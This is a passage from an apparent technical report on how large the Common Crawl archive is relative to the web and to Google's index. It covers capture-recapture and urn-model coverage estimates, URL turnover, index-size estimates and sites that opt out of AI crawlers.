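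The errors can differ greatly in size. For example, a site might have 100 articles of 5,000 bytes, each available at two addresses, and a footer that changes every month. If CCBot fetches all the addresses for twelve monthly snapshots, the archive contains 200 URLs and 1,200 digests. The articles contain 500,000 bytes of text. Counting by URL gives 1 million bytes, twice the actual amount, and counting by digest gives 6 million, twelve times the actual amount. In a single snapshot of this site, though, the digest count is exactly right, because it removes the copies and the footer hasn't had time to change.

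Counting by digest therefore works better for removing copies within one snapshot than for combining many snapshots. The problem remains in practice, but it is smaller than in the example because the crawler waits a long time before revisiting pages that don't change.

Counting by URL can also miss text. If a newspaper replaces all the headlines on its front page each month, twelve monthly captures contain twelve different texts, but a URL count includes only one. Someone collecting training data might want all twelve. An estimate of the amount of text on the web at a given time should include only one version, and the most recent capture is the natural choice.

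Neither method recognises near-duplicates, such as the copies with different "related stories" in the table. Common Crawl's engineer Sebastian Nagel told Behrendt in 2022 that duplicates and near-duplicates were a more serious problem for the archive's relevance than whether it should include pages from sites such as YouTube. He also wrote that much of the "duplicate noise" comes from links that add optional parts to a page's address, and that using sitemaps would avoid most of it. But CCBot was getting URLs from the sitemaps of only about 12 million of the more than 30 million domains it crawled.

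Distinct URLs are the right unit for a raw total, which includes copies at different addresses, so the 95 billion needs no correction for duplicates. An estimate of distinct text would need one. Subtracting the digest count from the URL count would not give the number of duplicates, because new versions of old pages add digests, while copies at different URLs share one. The researcher would have to extract the text from a sample of pages and compare it directly.

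## Using overlap over time to estimate the pages a crawl missed

CCBot has captured about 95 billion distinct URLs, but nobody can tell from that number alone how many it has missed. The overlap between snapshots gives a better idea. If two large snapshots share almost no URLs, each has probably captured only a small part of what was available, whereas if they are nearly identical, there is probably little left to capture.

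Biologists have counted animals this way for over a century. Suppose a biologist catches 200 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, and later catches 100 fish, of which 20 carry marks. Marked fish then make up about a fifth of the fish in the lake. Since there are 200 of them, the lake holds about 1,000 fish. In general, if the first sample contains $n_1$ items, the second contains $n_2$, and $m$ items are in both, the estimated population is

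$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The June and July 2017 snapshots shared about 520 million URLs. If each contained 2.89 billion, the formula gives a total of 2.89² / 0.52, or about 16 billion URLs, of which each snapshot captured 18 percent.

*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) lists the two usual assumptions behind this estimate. Being in one sample must not change an item's chance of being in the other, and nothing may enter or leave the population between the samples. The 2017 snapshots meet neither assumption, because Common Crawl's staff sought out new URLs for the July crawl, and people put pages online and took others down between June and July. The 16 billion figure is therefore only an illustration.

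### Why turnover breaks the estimate

Imagine a web of exactly 10 million URLs. Every month a tenth of them disappear and the same number of new ones replace them, and every month a crawler captures 3 million at random. Of the 3 million URLs in the first crawl, 2.7 million still exist a month later. The second crawl captures 30 percent of those, or 810,000. The formula gives 11.1 million URLs, 11 percent too many. For two crawls a year apart, the overlap is only about 254,000, and the estimate rises to 35 million.

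With only two crawls, a researcher can't distinguish URLs that disappeared from URLs that the second crawl happened to miss. A longer series makes the distinction possible because more URLs disappear as the gap between crawls grows, while the share that a crawl misses by chance stays the same.

Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, turned this idea into a method that needs nothing except an archive's own lists of URLs. They treat the web as an urn that always contains $N$ URLs. Two things happen at each crawl:

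1. A share $1-\alpha$ of the URLs leaves the urn, and the same number of new URLs replaces them. The survival rate $\alpha$ is the share that stays.
2. The crawler draws $M$ URLs at random. Its urn coverage is $c = M/N$.

Take the $M$ URLs in one crawl. After $\Delta t$ further crawls, $M\alpha^{\Delta t}$ of them are still in the urn, and each of these has a chance $c$ of being in the latest crawl. The expected overlap is therefore $M\alpha^{\Delta t}c$. Dividing by $M$ gives the containment, the share of the first crawl's URLs that are also in the later one:

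$$\text{containment} = c\,\alpha^{\Delta t}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into the equation of a straight line:

$$\log(\text{containment}) = \log c + \Delta t \,\log \alpha$$

So a researcher can plot the logarithm of the containment against the gap for every pair of crawls and fit a line through the points. The slope gives the survival rate, and the height of the line at a gap of zero gives the coverage. That height has to be extrapolated, because observing it would take two independent crawls of the same web at the same moment.

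In the imaginary web, the containment is 27 percent after one month and 24.3 percent after two. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the monthly survival rate, 0.9. Dividing 27 percent by 0.9 then removes one month of turnover and gives the correct coverage, 30 percent.

### The German Academic Web

Paris, Paris and Baumann tested the method on the German Academic Web, an archive of German university websites. They used 15 crawls from December 2013 to December 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 university domains, followed links outwards level by level, and stopped after roughly 100 million records.

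The line fitted to the 105 pairs of the fifteen crawls gave a coverage of 46 percent and a survival rate of 73 percent a year. It accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of containment. If nearly all of the 100 million records are distinct URLs, the crawler could have reached about 217 million.

If 73 percent of URLs survive each year, half disappear within about 2.2 years. Paris and colleagues note that this is close to the half-life of about two years that Wallace Koehler found for web pages in 2002. The agreement supports the slope because Koehler followed individual pages over time instead of comparing crawls.

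The coverage estimate has less support. If the way the crawler chooses pages raised every overlap by a fifth, the points would still lie on a straight line with the same slope, but the true coverage would be 38 percent instead of 46. An R² of 0.95 can't rule this out. Paris and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the overlaps matched the formula. This confirms the algebra, but it can't rule out such a bias either, because the simulation drew URLs at random and a real crawler doesn't.

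Paris and colleagues measure such habits by the ratio of the actual overlap to the overlap the model predicts. A ratio above one means the crawler returned to the same pages more than chance would explain. But they calculate the ratio from the distance between each point and the fitted line, so it shows only whether some pairs of crawls overlap more than others. A bias shared by all pairs shifts the line itself and does not show up in the ratio.

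They also fitted a separate line for each starting crawl, and the estimated coverage rose between 2013 and 2021. Either the crawler was capturing more of the available pages or fewer pages were available. Part of the rise may come from the method, because a crawl from 2020 can be compared with later crawls only over short gaps. If overlap falls fastest at first, a line fitted to short gaps is steeper and starts higher. But the lines were roughly parallel, which suggests this effect was small.

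There is better evidence that pages don't all disappear at the same rate. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) extracted text from 26 crawls of the same German archive and then tried to download a random sample of the pages again in August 2026. This succeeded for 75 percent of the pages from June 2025 and 19 percent of those from February 2013. If 27 percent of the remaining pages had disappeared every year, only about 1.4 percent of the 2013 pages would have been left.

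The two survival rates measure slightly different things. Idahl and colleagues counted a page as recovered if any of the addresses where its text had appeared still worked, even if the text there had since changed. They counted a page that blocked crawlers as lost. But the difference between 1.4 and 19 percent is probably too large for such details to explain. Some pages last far longer than others, so a single survival rate can't describe them all.

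### The discovery curve

Containment compares two crawls at a time. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, the July 2026 paper by Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, adds a second measure, the discovery curve. The curve shows the total number of distinct URLs in an archive after each successive crawl.

The same urn model predicts the shape of this curve. Let $s_T$ be the share of the URLs now in the urn that the crawler has captured at least once in $T$ crawls. Before the next crawl, turnover reduces this share to $\alpha s_T$, because the new URLs are all unseen. The crawler then captures a share $c$ of everything, including a share $c$ of the unseen URLs, so

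$$s_{T+1} = c + \alpha(1-c)\,s_T$$

with $s_0 = 0$. Of the $M$ URLs in that crawl, a share $\alpha s_T$ was already in the archive and the rest are new. Adding up the new URLs from all $T$ crawls gives the discovery curve:

$$\frac{U(T)}{M} = \nu T + \frac{\alpha c\,(1-q^T)}{(1-q)^2}$$

where $q = \alpha(1-c)$ and $\nu = (1-\alpha)/(1-q)$. The second term levels off as $q^T$ shrinks towards zero. The first keeps growing, because every crawl finds some URLs that didn't exist before. In the long run, new URLs make up a share $\nu$ of each crawl.

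In the imaginary web, where the survival rate is 0.9 and coverage is 0.3, the second crawl adds 0.73 times as many new URLs as the first, the third adds 0.56 times as many, and the fourth 0.45. Together, the four crawls find 2.74 times as many URLs as one crawl. The population is 1/0.3 = 3.33 times as large as one crawl. The table covers the same web over a longer period, with all quantities except percentages in units of one crawl.

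| Crawls combined | New URLs in the latest crawl | Distinct URLs in the archive | Of these, still online | Share of live URLs captured so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2.74 | 2.28 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.34 | 3.47 | 2.53 | 76% |
| 12 | 0.27 | 5.21 | 2.69 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 29.00 | 2.70 | 81% |

After six crawls, the archive has more distinct URLs than the live web has pages, but the crawler has still missed about a quarter of the live pages. After 100 crawls, the archive is 29 times as large as one crawl and almost nine times as large as the live web, and more than 90 percent of its URLs are dead. It is still missing 19 percent of the live pages, mostly because they are too new for the crawler to have reached.

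The union of crawls over many years is therefore a different stock from the web on a given date. The 95 billion URLs that CCBot has ever captured are such a union. Multiplying their number by the average text per page estimates the text that was online at some time since 2008, excluding pages CCBot never captured. Estimating how much text is online today requires removing the dead pages and adding the live pages CCBot missed.

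The number of dead pages could be large. Idahl and colleagues could still download 36 percent of the web pages across all the crawls in the German archive. If the same were true of Common Crawl, about 34 billion of its 95 billion URLs would still be online. The true number could be quite different, because university sites may well have longer or shorter lives than the average site, and the two archives have different mixes of old and new pages.

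For some purposes, dead pages should stay in the total. A developer can train a language model on a page from 2015 as long as the archive has a copy. The developer's total may differ severalfold from that of someone measuring today's web, even if neither has made a mistake.

### A permanent core

Both the containment line and the discovery curve depend on the same two numbers, $c$ and $\alpha$. If the urn model is right, fitting either one to the same archive should give the same values. The July paper tests the model this way on 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025. It uses registered domains instead of URLs and counts a domain as captured if the snapshot has at least one page from it.

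The fit to containment gave a higher survival rate and higher coverage than the fit to the discovery curve. This would happen if some domains appear in nearly every snapshot while others come and go. Domains that keep returning make up much of any overlap, so containment depends mostly on them. They add nothing to the discovery curve after the first crawl, so its growth depends on the other domains.

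The three engineers therefore divided the urn into two parts. A core, with a share $\kappa$ of all the domains, never disappears, and the crawler captures all of it every time. The remaining domains have their own survival rate $\alpha$ and coverage $c$. One crawl then captures a share $\kappa + (1-\kappa)c$ of the urn, and the containment becomes

$$\frac{\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c^2\alpha^{\Delta t}}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c}$$

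The overlap no longer shrinks towards zero. As the gap grows, the second term in the numerator fades and only the core remains.

Fitting this model separately to containment and to the discovery curve gave a core of about 40 percent in both cases. This agreement is better evidence for the model than a closer fit to the data, because adding a parameter nearly always improves a fit, but nothing forced the two fits to give the same value. They disagreed about the coverage of the other domains, so coverage probably varies among those domains too. Some may appear in most snapshots and others in only one or two.

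The paper gives Common Crawl's coverage of domains as about 0.78. This is probably the coverage of the non-core domains only. The paper compares it with 0.51 for the German archive, and 0.51 comes from a fit of the two-part model, in which $c$ refers to the part outside the core. If the same is true of 0.78, the coverage of all domains is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.78 = 0.868$$

or about 87 percent per crawl. If 0.78 already includes the core, the coverage of the other domains is only about 63 percent. By the first reading, the 34.2 million domains in the November 2026 snapshot would be part of a population of some 39 million.

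Nagel's slides *Common Crawl* (2023) allow a rough comparison. CCBot's fetch list at the time had URLs from 45 million domains, and the crawler successfully fetched pages from 35 million of them, or 78 percent. The match with 0.78 may be a coincidence, because the list must have contained some dead domains, which are no longer in the urn, and it left out any domain that Common Crawl had not selected for that crawl.

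For the German archive's crawls from 2013 to 2019, the two-part model gives a much smaller core of 6 percent, this time counted by URL. Total coverage is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51, or about 54 percent, compared with 46 percent in the simpler model. Survival outside the core is 62 percent from one half-yearly crawl to the next, whereas the simpler model's 73 percent a year is equivalent to 85 percent per half-year. Yet both models predict that two crawls half a year apart share about 39 percent of their URLs.

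The two sets of crawls are not identical, so some of the difference may come from the data. But the comparison shows that models with nearly the same short-term overlap can imply quite different rates of turnover. Coverage is less sensitive here, and Idahl and colleagues reasonably describe it as roughly half.

### Uneven chances of capture

The more general problem is that some pages are much easier to capture than others, and a core is one example. Suppose a site has 10,000 URLs that never change. The crawler captures 1,000 popular ones every time and has a 10 percent chance of capturing each of the other 9,000. It captures 1,900 URLs per crawl on average, so its coverage is 19 percent.

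Two crawls of 1,900 URLs each share all 1,000 popular URLs and about 90 others. The two-sample formula estimates the total as 1,900² / 1,090, or about 3,300 URLs, which is a third of the correct number. Each crawl therefore appears to cover 57 percent of the URLs. Most of the overlap comes from popular pages, which make each crawl seem more complete than it is.

The size of the error depends on how much the chances vary. If the average chance of capture is $\bar p$ and its variance is $\sigma^2$, then two independent crawls on the same day have a containment of

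$$\bar p + \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar p}$$

The true coverage is $\bar p$, so any variation in $p$ makes the estimate of coverage too high and the estimate of the population too low. In the example, the variance is 0.073, so the estimated coverage is 0.19 + 0.073/0.19, or 57 percent.

Paris and colleagues argue that the urn coverage is still meaningful even if a crawl is not random. Comparing any crawl with a random sample of $M$ URLs would give an expected overlap of $c$, because each of the crawl's URLs would have a chance $M/N$ of being in the sample. This is correct, but no such sample exists. The method instead compares two crawls by the same program, which tends to collect the same pages each time.

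The problem has affected estimates of the web's size before. According to Paris and colleagues, Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated the size of the indexable web in 1998 from the overlaps between six search engines. Lawrence and Giles knew that search engines tend to find the same pages, and described their result as a lower bound. In 2004 Adrian Dobra and Stephen Fienberg analysed the same data with a model in which some pages are easier to find than others, and got an estimate about 2.5 times as large.

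More elaborate models don't fully solve the problem, because they have to assume something about pages that no crawl has captured. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) cites work by William Link showing that simple models can fit the observed data almost equally well and still imply completely different numbers of unobserved individuals. In the example above, the site could have another million URLs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of capture, and the crawls would look the same.

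Johndrow and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Suppose a researcher even knew the probability $p$ that each captured item would turn up in at least one sample. The natural estimate of the population is the sum of $1/p$ over the captured items, since an item with a one-in-ten chance stands for about ten like it. The mean squared error of this estimate is

$$N\left(E\!\left[\frac{1}{p}\right] - 1\right)$$

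where $E[1/p]$ is the average of $1/p$ over the whole population. If many items have a chance close to zero, this average can be infinite. It is infinite even when the chances are spread evenly between zero and one. A single capture of a very unlikely item can then change the whole estimate.

Their solution is to estimate a smaller population, such as the items with at least a 1 percent chance of appearing in one of the samples. For web pages, this would exclude URLs that CCBot will almost never reach. The resulting total would be easier to defend, but it would not be the size of the whole web.

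### Return visits

Common Crawl's snapshots differ from random draws because pages have unequal chances of being fetched, and because whether CCBot fetches a page this month also depends on what happened on its last visit. Replying to Kim (2023), in *Question about the process of crawling*, Nagel wrote that the revisit schedule takes into account a page's score, any changes to it, the server's response, the type of file and a random factor.

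The crawl schedule can raise the overlap by bringing CCBot back to the same busy pages every month, or lower it by spacing out visits to pages that don't change. Suppose CCBot captured a different tenth of a set of old articles each month and repeated the cycle every ten months. Each snapshot would cover 10 percent of them. Successive snapshots would share none of these articles, so the two-sample formula would give an infinite population. Snapshots ten months apart would contain the same articles, so the coverage would appear to be 100 percent.

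*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances of capture can bias an estimate in arbitrary ways. If the crawls were independent, this assumption would always make the estimate too low, but CCBot's schedule makes them dependent. For Common Crawl's URLs, it isn't clear in advance whether unequal chances of capture or dependence between crawls has the larger effect.

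Nagel also told Kim that about 60 percent of captures in the crawls of that time were revisits. The earlier capture may be years old, while containment compares only two snapshots, so this figure isn't the share of URLs that successive snapshots had in common. In the imaginary web, 73 percent of captures are revisits in the long run, while neighbouring crawls have 27 percent of their URLs in common.

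### From domains to URLs and text

Common Crawl's 87 percent coverage is a share of domains, not pages, and a domain with a million pages counts as fully covered if CCBot has captured one of them. According to Nagel, domain budgets in 2022 ranged from 35 million URLs for the top domains to 1,000 for domains that ranked very low or were new to the crawler. A new site with 100,000 pages could therefore contribute at most 1 percent of its pages to a snapshot.

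Nagel's slides also suggest that coverage is much lower for URLs. An average snapshot at the time had 3 billion captures, and the links on those pages pointed to more than 25 billion distinct URLs. If all of these URLs worked, the snapshot contained at most about 12 percent as many pages as it linked to. Many of the links are probably broken, blocked or duplicates, which would make the real coverage higher, but pages that the snapshot didn't link to would make it lower.

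Neither of the two Paris papers estimates the coverage of Common Crawl's URLs. The counts of new URLs narrow it down somewhat. New URLs made up about 31 percent of captures in recent releases. Setting $\nu$, the long-run share of new URLs in the urn model, to 0.31 gives

$$c \approx 2.23 \times \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

This still leaves one equation with two unknowns, the survival rate and the coverage. If 90 percent of URLs survive from month to month, coverage is about 25 percent, and a snapshot of 2.2 billion URLs comes from a population of about 9 billion. If URLs survive at the rate found in the German archive, 73 percent a year or 97.4 percent a month, coverage is about 6 percent and the population is about 37 billion. The same share of new URLs therefore fits populations that differ by a factor of four. Both calculations also assume that CCBot samples URLs at random, which it doesn't.

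The overlaps between snapshots would supply the missing equation. A researcher could fit the containment line to the URL overlaps that Common Crawl publishes.

Even a good estimate would apply only to the URLs in the urn, meaning those the crawler could have fetched under its own rules. The operators of the German archive excluded audio and video files, and at some point stopped crawling hosts such as e-learning systems and document repositories. When they remove a host, its pages leave the urn, so the estimated coverage can rise even though the archive has become less complete. For Common Crawl, sites that block CCBot are also outside the urn.

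The July paper conjectures that the operator controls $c$, mostly through page budgets and the revisit schedule, while the web determines $\alpha$. The survival rate also depends partly on the crawler, since a page that falls permanently below a ranking threshold looks the same in the data as one its owner deleted.

A further complication is that the text at a URL can change. The simple urn model predicts that in the long run about 27 percent of the URLs in each German crawl will be new. Idahl and colleagues found that in June 2025, 40.5 percent of the tokens on web pages were in texts absent from every earlier crawl. Much of the difference probably comes from old pages with new text, although long new documents would also raise the share of tokens.

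The amount of text in an archive can depend heavily on a few sites. In the German archive, ten domains supply 36 percent of the tokens from web pages but only 5 percent of the documents, so a crawler that missed them would lose a much larger share of the text than of the documents.

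## How much of the search-indexed web Common Crawl holds

The urn model's coverage estimates leave out pages that CCBot couldn't fetch under its own rules. Researchers need an outside measure of the indexed web's size, such as the number of pages in Google's index, to compare it with Common Crawl.

Index coverage is the number of distinct URLs in Common Crawl divided by the estimated number of pages in the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues put the first number at 75 billion and the second at 250 billion, which gives

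$$\frac{75}{250} = 30\%$$

The estimate of 250 billion indexed pages is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages, so Common Crawl could hold anywhere from 6 to 75 percent of the indexed web.

Coincidentally, Common Crawl also had about 250 billion captures at the time. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the archive as containing about 250 billion pages. Dividing that figure by the 250 billion pages in Google's index would suggest that Common Crawl had as many pages as Google.

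### Estimating the size of Google's index

Villalobos and colleagues adapted a method that van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder published in 2016. Suppose a word appears on 1 percent of the pages in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it. If the word is equally common in Google's index, the index has 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, ranging from common to rare, taking the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, and the result counts from Google's search interface for software. Google's ordinary search page gives counts about half as large for the same words. Villalobos and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it isn't clear which counts are more accurate. The lower counts would reduce the estimate to about 125 billion pages and raise Common Crawl's coverage of the index to 60 percent.

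The interval of 100 to 1,200 billion describes how widely the estimates from single words differ. If the words' errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the median of 100 words would be accurate to within about 16 percent. But errors shared by all the words don't cancel. If Google's programming interface doubles every count, using more words won't help. The wide interval is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the 16 percent figure, although it wasn't designed to measure shared errors.

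The word frequencies are another possible source of shared error. They come from RefinedWeb, which is drawn from Common Crawl, so the estimate of Google's index assumes that the index and Common Crawl contain similar text. Villalobos and colleagues checked whether word frequencies had changed between 2013 and 2021 and found that the changes altered the estimate by less than 10 percent. This shows that Common Crawl's word frequencies are stable over time, but not that they match those of Google's index.

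Differences in language could matter more. About 45 percent of Common Crawl's pages are in English. Villalobos and colleagues cite two other estimates of the English share of the web, 58.8 percent and 20 percent. If English made up only 20 percent of Google's index, the same number of English pages would imply an index 2.25 times as large, or about 560 billion pages. Common Crawl would then hold 13 percent of the index.

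Van den Bosch and colleagues found an index of tens of billions of pages between 2006 and 2015. Villalobos and colleagues attribute most of the gap between that figure and 250 billion to the choice of interface. But the interface accounts for only a factor of two, and halving 250 billion leaves 125 billion, still well above the earlier figure.

### Court records and Google's own statements

A larger figure, 400 billion documents, comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Kenneth Dintzer, a lawyer for the Department of Justice, asked Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." He agreed that the number had come down for a time, but said he did not know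 whether the size of the index had changed in the previous three years.

Nayak did not confirm the figure, so Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google's Search Index Size?*, an article on a search-marketing site, overstates when it says the questioning revealed it. Dintzer may well have taken the number from an internal Google document, so it deserves some weight, but it is a lawyer's figure for 2020. It may also include many documents that aren't web pages. Zyppy suggests Google's index contains vast numbers of books, patents, PDFs and scientific papers, while CCBot collects few PDFs.

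On an undated page about how its search engine works, Google writes only that its index covers "hundreds of billions of webpages". This wording makes an index of 100 billion pages unlikely but fits both 250 billion and 400 billion.

More recent court documents don't give a page count. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reports on an affidavit by Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, which includes a diagram in which only a small fraction of the pages Google crawls enter its index.

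The same case could eventually produce an exact answer. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors a list of the URLs in its index, along with information for identifying duplicates. Competitors would receive the list only once, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. Google has appealed. A competitor with the list could match it against Common Crawl's public index and count the URLs that appear in both.

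Tech Policy Press also reports that Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's. Even if the two indexes shared no pages, adding the rival's to Google's would increase the total by at most a tenth. Villalobos and colleagues allow for the whole indexed web being two to five times as large as Google's index, which looks high if the tenfold gap is right.

The table compares the possible denominators. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 95 billion URLs for late 2026. This column combines a recent count of the archive with older estimates of the index, so it is accurate only if the index has stayed about the same size.

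| Estimate of Google's index | Pages (billions) | Coverage with 75 billion URLs | Coverage with 95 billion URLs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower end of the interval | 100 | 75% | 95% |
| Median, with counts from the search page | 125 | 60% | 76% |
| Median | 250 | 30% | 38% |
| Mean | 330 | 23% | 29% |
| Government lawyer's figure for 2020 | 400 | 19% | 24% |
| Median, if the index is 20% English | 560 | 13% | 17% |
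| Upper end of the interval | 1,200 | 6% | 8% |

### Why index coverage is not a true share

An index coverage of 30 percent does not mean that Common Crawl has 30 percent of the pages in Google's index. If $C$ is the set of URLs in Common Crawl and $G$ is the set in Google's index, the true share is

$$\frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|} = \frac{|C|}{|G|} \times \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|}$$

The first factor on the right is index coverage. The second is the share of Common Crawl's URLs that are also in Google's index. Nobody has measured this share, but it must be less than one, because Common Crawl's total includes dead pages and pages that Google chose not to index.

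Dead pages alone could greatly lower Common Crawl's share of the search index. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which 2 to 16 percent of links break each year. After ten years, 82 percent of URLs would still work at the lower rate and 17 percent at the higher one. If about 34 billion of Common Crawl's 95 billion URLs are still online, as the German university archive suggests, they would make up at most 14 percent of an index of 250 billion.

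Google also leaves out most of the pages it finds. In 2016 it said it knew of 130 trillion pages, up from 30 trillion in 2013, and Google's Gary Illyes clarified that not all of these were in the index (Search Engine Roundtable, 2016). Nayak testified that the web contains a lot of spam and that Google wants to index the useful parts. Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from low-ranking sites, but it doesn't judge each page's usefulness in the same way. If Google had rejected a quarter of the 34 billion live URLs, Common Crawl's true share of the index would fall from 14 percent to about 10 percent.

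Index coverage can also rise without the crawl improving. Common Crawl adds about 8 billion new URLs a year and never subtracts dead ones, while Google's index has not clearly grown. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that Google may keep its index within a fixed range to control costs, replacing the least valuable pages as better ones appear. In that case, index coverage would rise by about three percentage points a year and eventually pass 100 percent, even if Common Crawl still lacked most of the pages in the index.

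These problems don't affect the estimated amount of text in the indexed web. Dividing the text in Common Crawl's 75 billion URLs by the index coverage of 75/250 gives 250 billion pages times the average text per page, because the 75 billion cancels. The estimate therefore depends on the size of Google's index and on whether pages in Common Crawl are about as long as pages in the index.

### The dispute over representativeness

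Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for treating Common Crawl as representative of the indexed web: it crawls in similar ways to search engines, and such a large archive is unlikely to have any significant bias. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, but the second is weak because a large sample reduces only random error. If a crawler collects too many of certain kinds of page, collecting billions more in the same way won't correct the imbalance.

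In a study published by the Mozilla Foundation, Baack concludes that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web. He argues that the crawler's preference for well-linked domains makes it less likely to include sites from digitally marginalised communities. He also finds a strong skew towards English. Ilyankou and colleagues repeat his conclusion.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses Common Crawl as the best available version of the crawlable web, partly because researchers can sample its pages with known probabilities. This is a good reason to use the archive, but it doesn't show that pages outside it are similar to those inside.

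The disagreement is partly about what Common Crawl should represent. Baack compares it with the web as a whole, and Villalobos and colleagues compare it with the pages that search engines keep. Google also selects pages by quality, and Nayak described links as one of the signals it has used to order its index. An archive that favours well-linked pages could therefore be a poor sample of the web but a fairly good sample of Google's index.

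Data from another search engine provide some evidence for this. *ClueWeb22* (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a project led by Microsoft researchers, sampled 10 billion pages from the index of a commercial search engine. About 40 percent were in English, close to Common Crawl's 45 percent. The comparison is only approximate because the sample favours pages that people are likely to click on in search results.

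ClueWeb22 also shows how a preference for popular pages could distort the average length. Its 200 million most popular pages average about 3,500 tokens of main text, the next 1.8 billion about 3,000, and the other 8 billion about 1,300. If popular pages of 3,000 tokens make up 20 percent of an index and less popular pages of 1,300 tokens make up the rest, the index averages 1,640 tokens per page. An archive with 40 percent popular pages would average 1,980, and an estimate for the index based on that average would be 21 percent too high.

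The true bias could be larger or smaller. ClueWeb22 leaves out what Overwijk and colleagues call the "super tail", the majority of pages that crawlers discover but people barely visit. They found these pages to be of quite low quality, and Google probably leaves out many of them too. Common Crawl may contain a good number, which would pull its average in the other direction if they are short.

### Scripts, logins and blocked crawlers

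Some pages are in Google's index but have little or no text in Common Crawl. Many sites send a nearly empty HTML page and use scripts to load the text in the visitor's browser. Google runs these scripts before indexing a page, whereas CCBot stores the HTML that the server first sends. The URL still counts towards Common Crawl's coverage of the index, even though the archive lacks most of the page's text. Running the scripts for the whole archive would require many more downloads, since Overwijk and colleagues report that displaying one web page takes more than 50 additional files on average.

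Common Crawl and search indexes both normally omit pages behind a login, so these pages affect estimates for the whole web but not for the indexed web.

Some sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, but allow Google's, which reduces the share of Google's index that Common Crawl holds. Baack cites the *New York Times* as an example and notes that the newspaper also pressed Common Crawl to remove pages already in its archive. Blocking usually stops only new captures, so older pages from these sites can remain in the archive.

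*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a study of how websites opt out of AI training, gives the most detailed recent figures. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled 3.4 million reachable sites in five national domains, using lists of the domains in Common Crawl. The share of sites that had opted out ranged from 0.7 percent for Germany to 3.8 percent for the Czech Republic. But lists made from Common Crawl leave out sites that have always blocked CCBot, so Lawenda also drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains. Of the reachable sites in that sample, 4.3 percent had opted out. The Common Crawl list missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

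An opt-out does not always block CCBot. Some sites only state that developers may not train on their pages, and others name only particular crawlers. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that blocked CCBot ranged from 18 percent in Hungary to 53 percent in Poland. If the missing third of Slovak opt-outs all blocked CCBot, they would make up about 1.4 percent of reachable Slovak sites.

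Larger sites block AI crawlers much more often. Lawenda cites a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites completely blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. The rate for CCBot is probably lower, since many sites block only one of the two. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in 2026 that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

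In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in three AI training collections, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample of domains, according to Lawenda. Blocking could therefore remove a larger share of the text than of the sites.

All these surveys rely on what sites publish, mostly in robots.txt, and can miss blocks set elsewhere. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has asked the owners of new domains whether its network should block AI crawlers. Such a block can stop a crawler that robots.txt allows.

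### Looking pages up directly

The most direct way to measure the true share would be to draw a random sample of URLs from Google's index and look each one up in Common Crawl. If the sample had 1,000 URLs and Common Crawl held 30 percent of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The lookup is easy, but the sample is hard to get because a Google search returns only the highest-ranking pages. No one seems to have published such a test.

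Overwijk and colleagues came fairly close to measuring how much of the search-indexed web Common Crawl holds. They compared the URLs in ClueWeb22 with those in two Common Crawl snapshots and found that the collections differ significantly. But two snapshots contain only a small part of the archive's distinct URLs, so many pages missing from them could be in other snapshots.

Lawenda's Slovak sample provides a proper lookup test for domains. Of 10,000 domains drawn at random from the 493,505 on the register, 2,254 appeared in Common Crawl's snapshots from July to September 2026. That is 22.5 percent, with a margin of error under one percentage point.

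A registered domain doesn't necessarily have a website. Only 7,787 of the 10,000 were reachable, so Common Crawl had found at most 29 percent of the reachable ones. Many of the missing domains may have only a placeholder page, in which case the archive has more than 29 percent of the text. But the archive may have only a few of the pages on the domains it does include.

Coverage also varies between countries. Lawenda's lists contain 13.4 percent of registered domains in Germany, 18.3 percent in Hungary, 22.7 percent in the Czech Republic and 23.7 percent in Slovakia. Poland's 31 percent isn't comparable, because Lawenda added domains from nine earlier crawls and from links. The Slovak figure is slightly higher than the hit rate in the random sample, possibly because the list contains domains whose registration has since lapsed. These would inflate the figure just as dead pages inflate index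 coverage.

These percentages are far below the 87 percent of domains that the urn model implies for a single snapshot. The two results are compatible because the urn model excludes domains that no seed or link has ever led CCBot to, while the Slovak register includes them.

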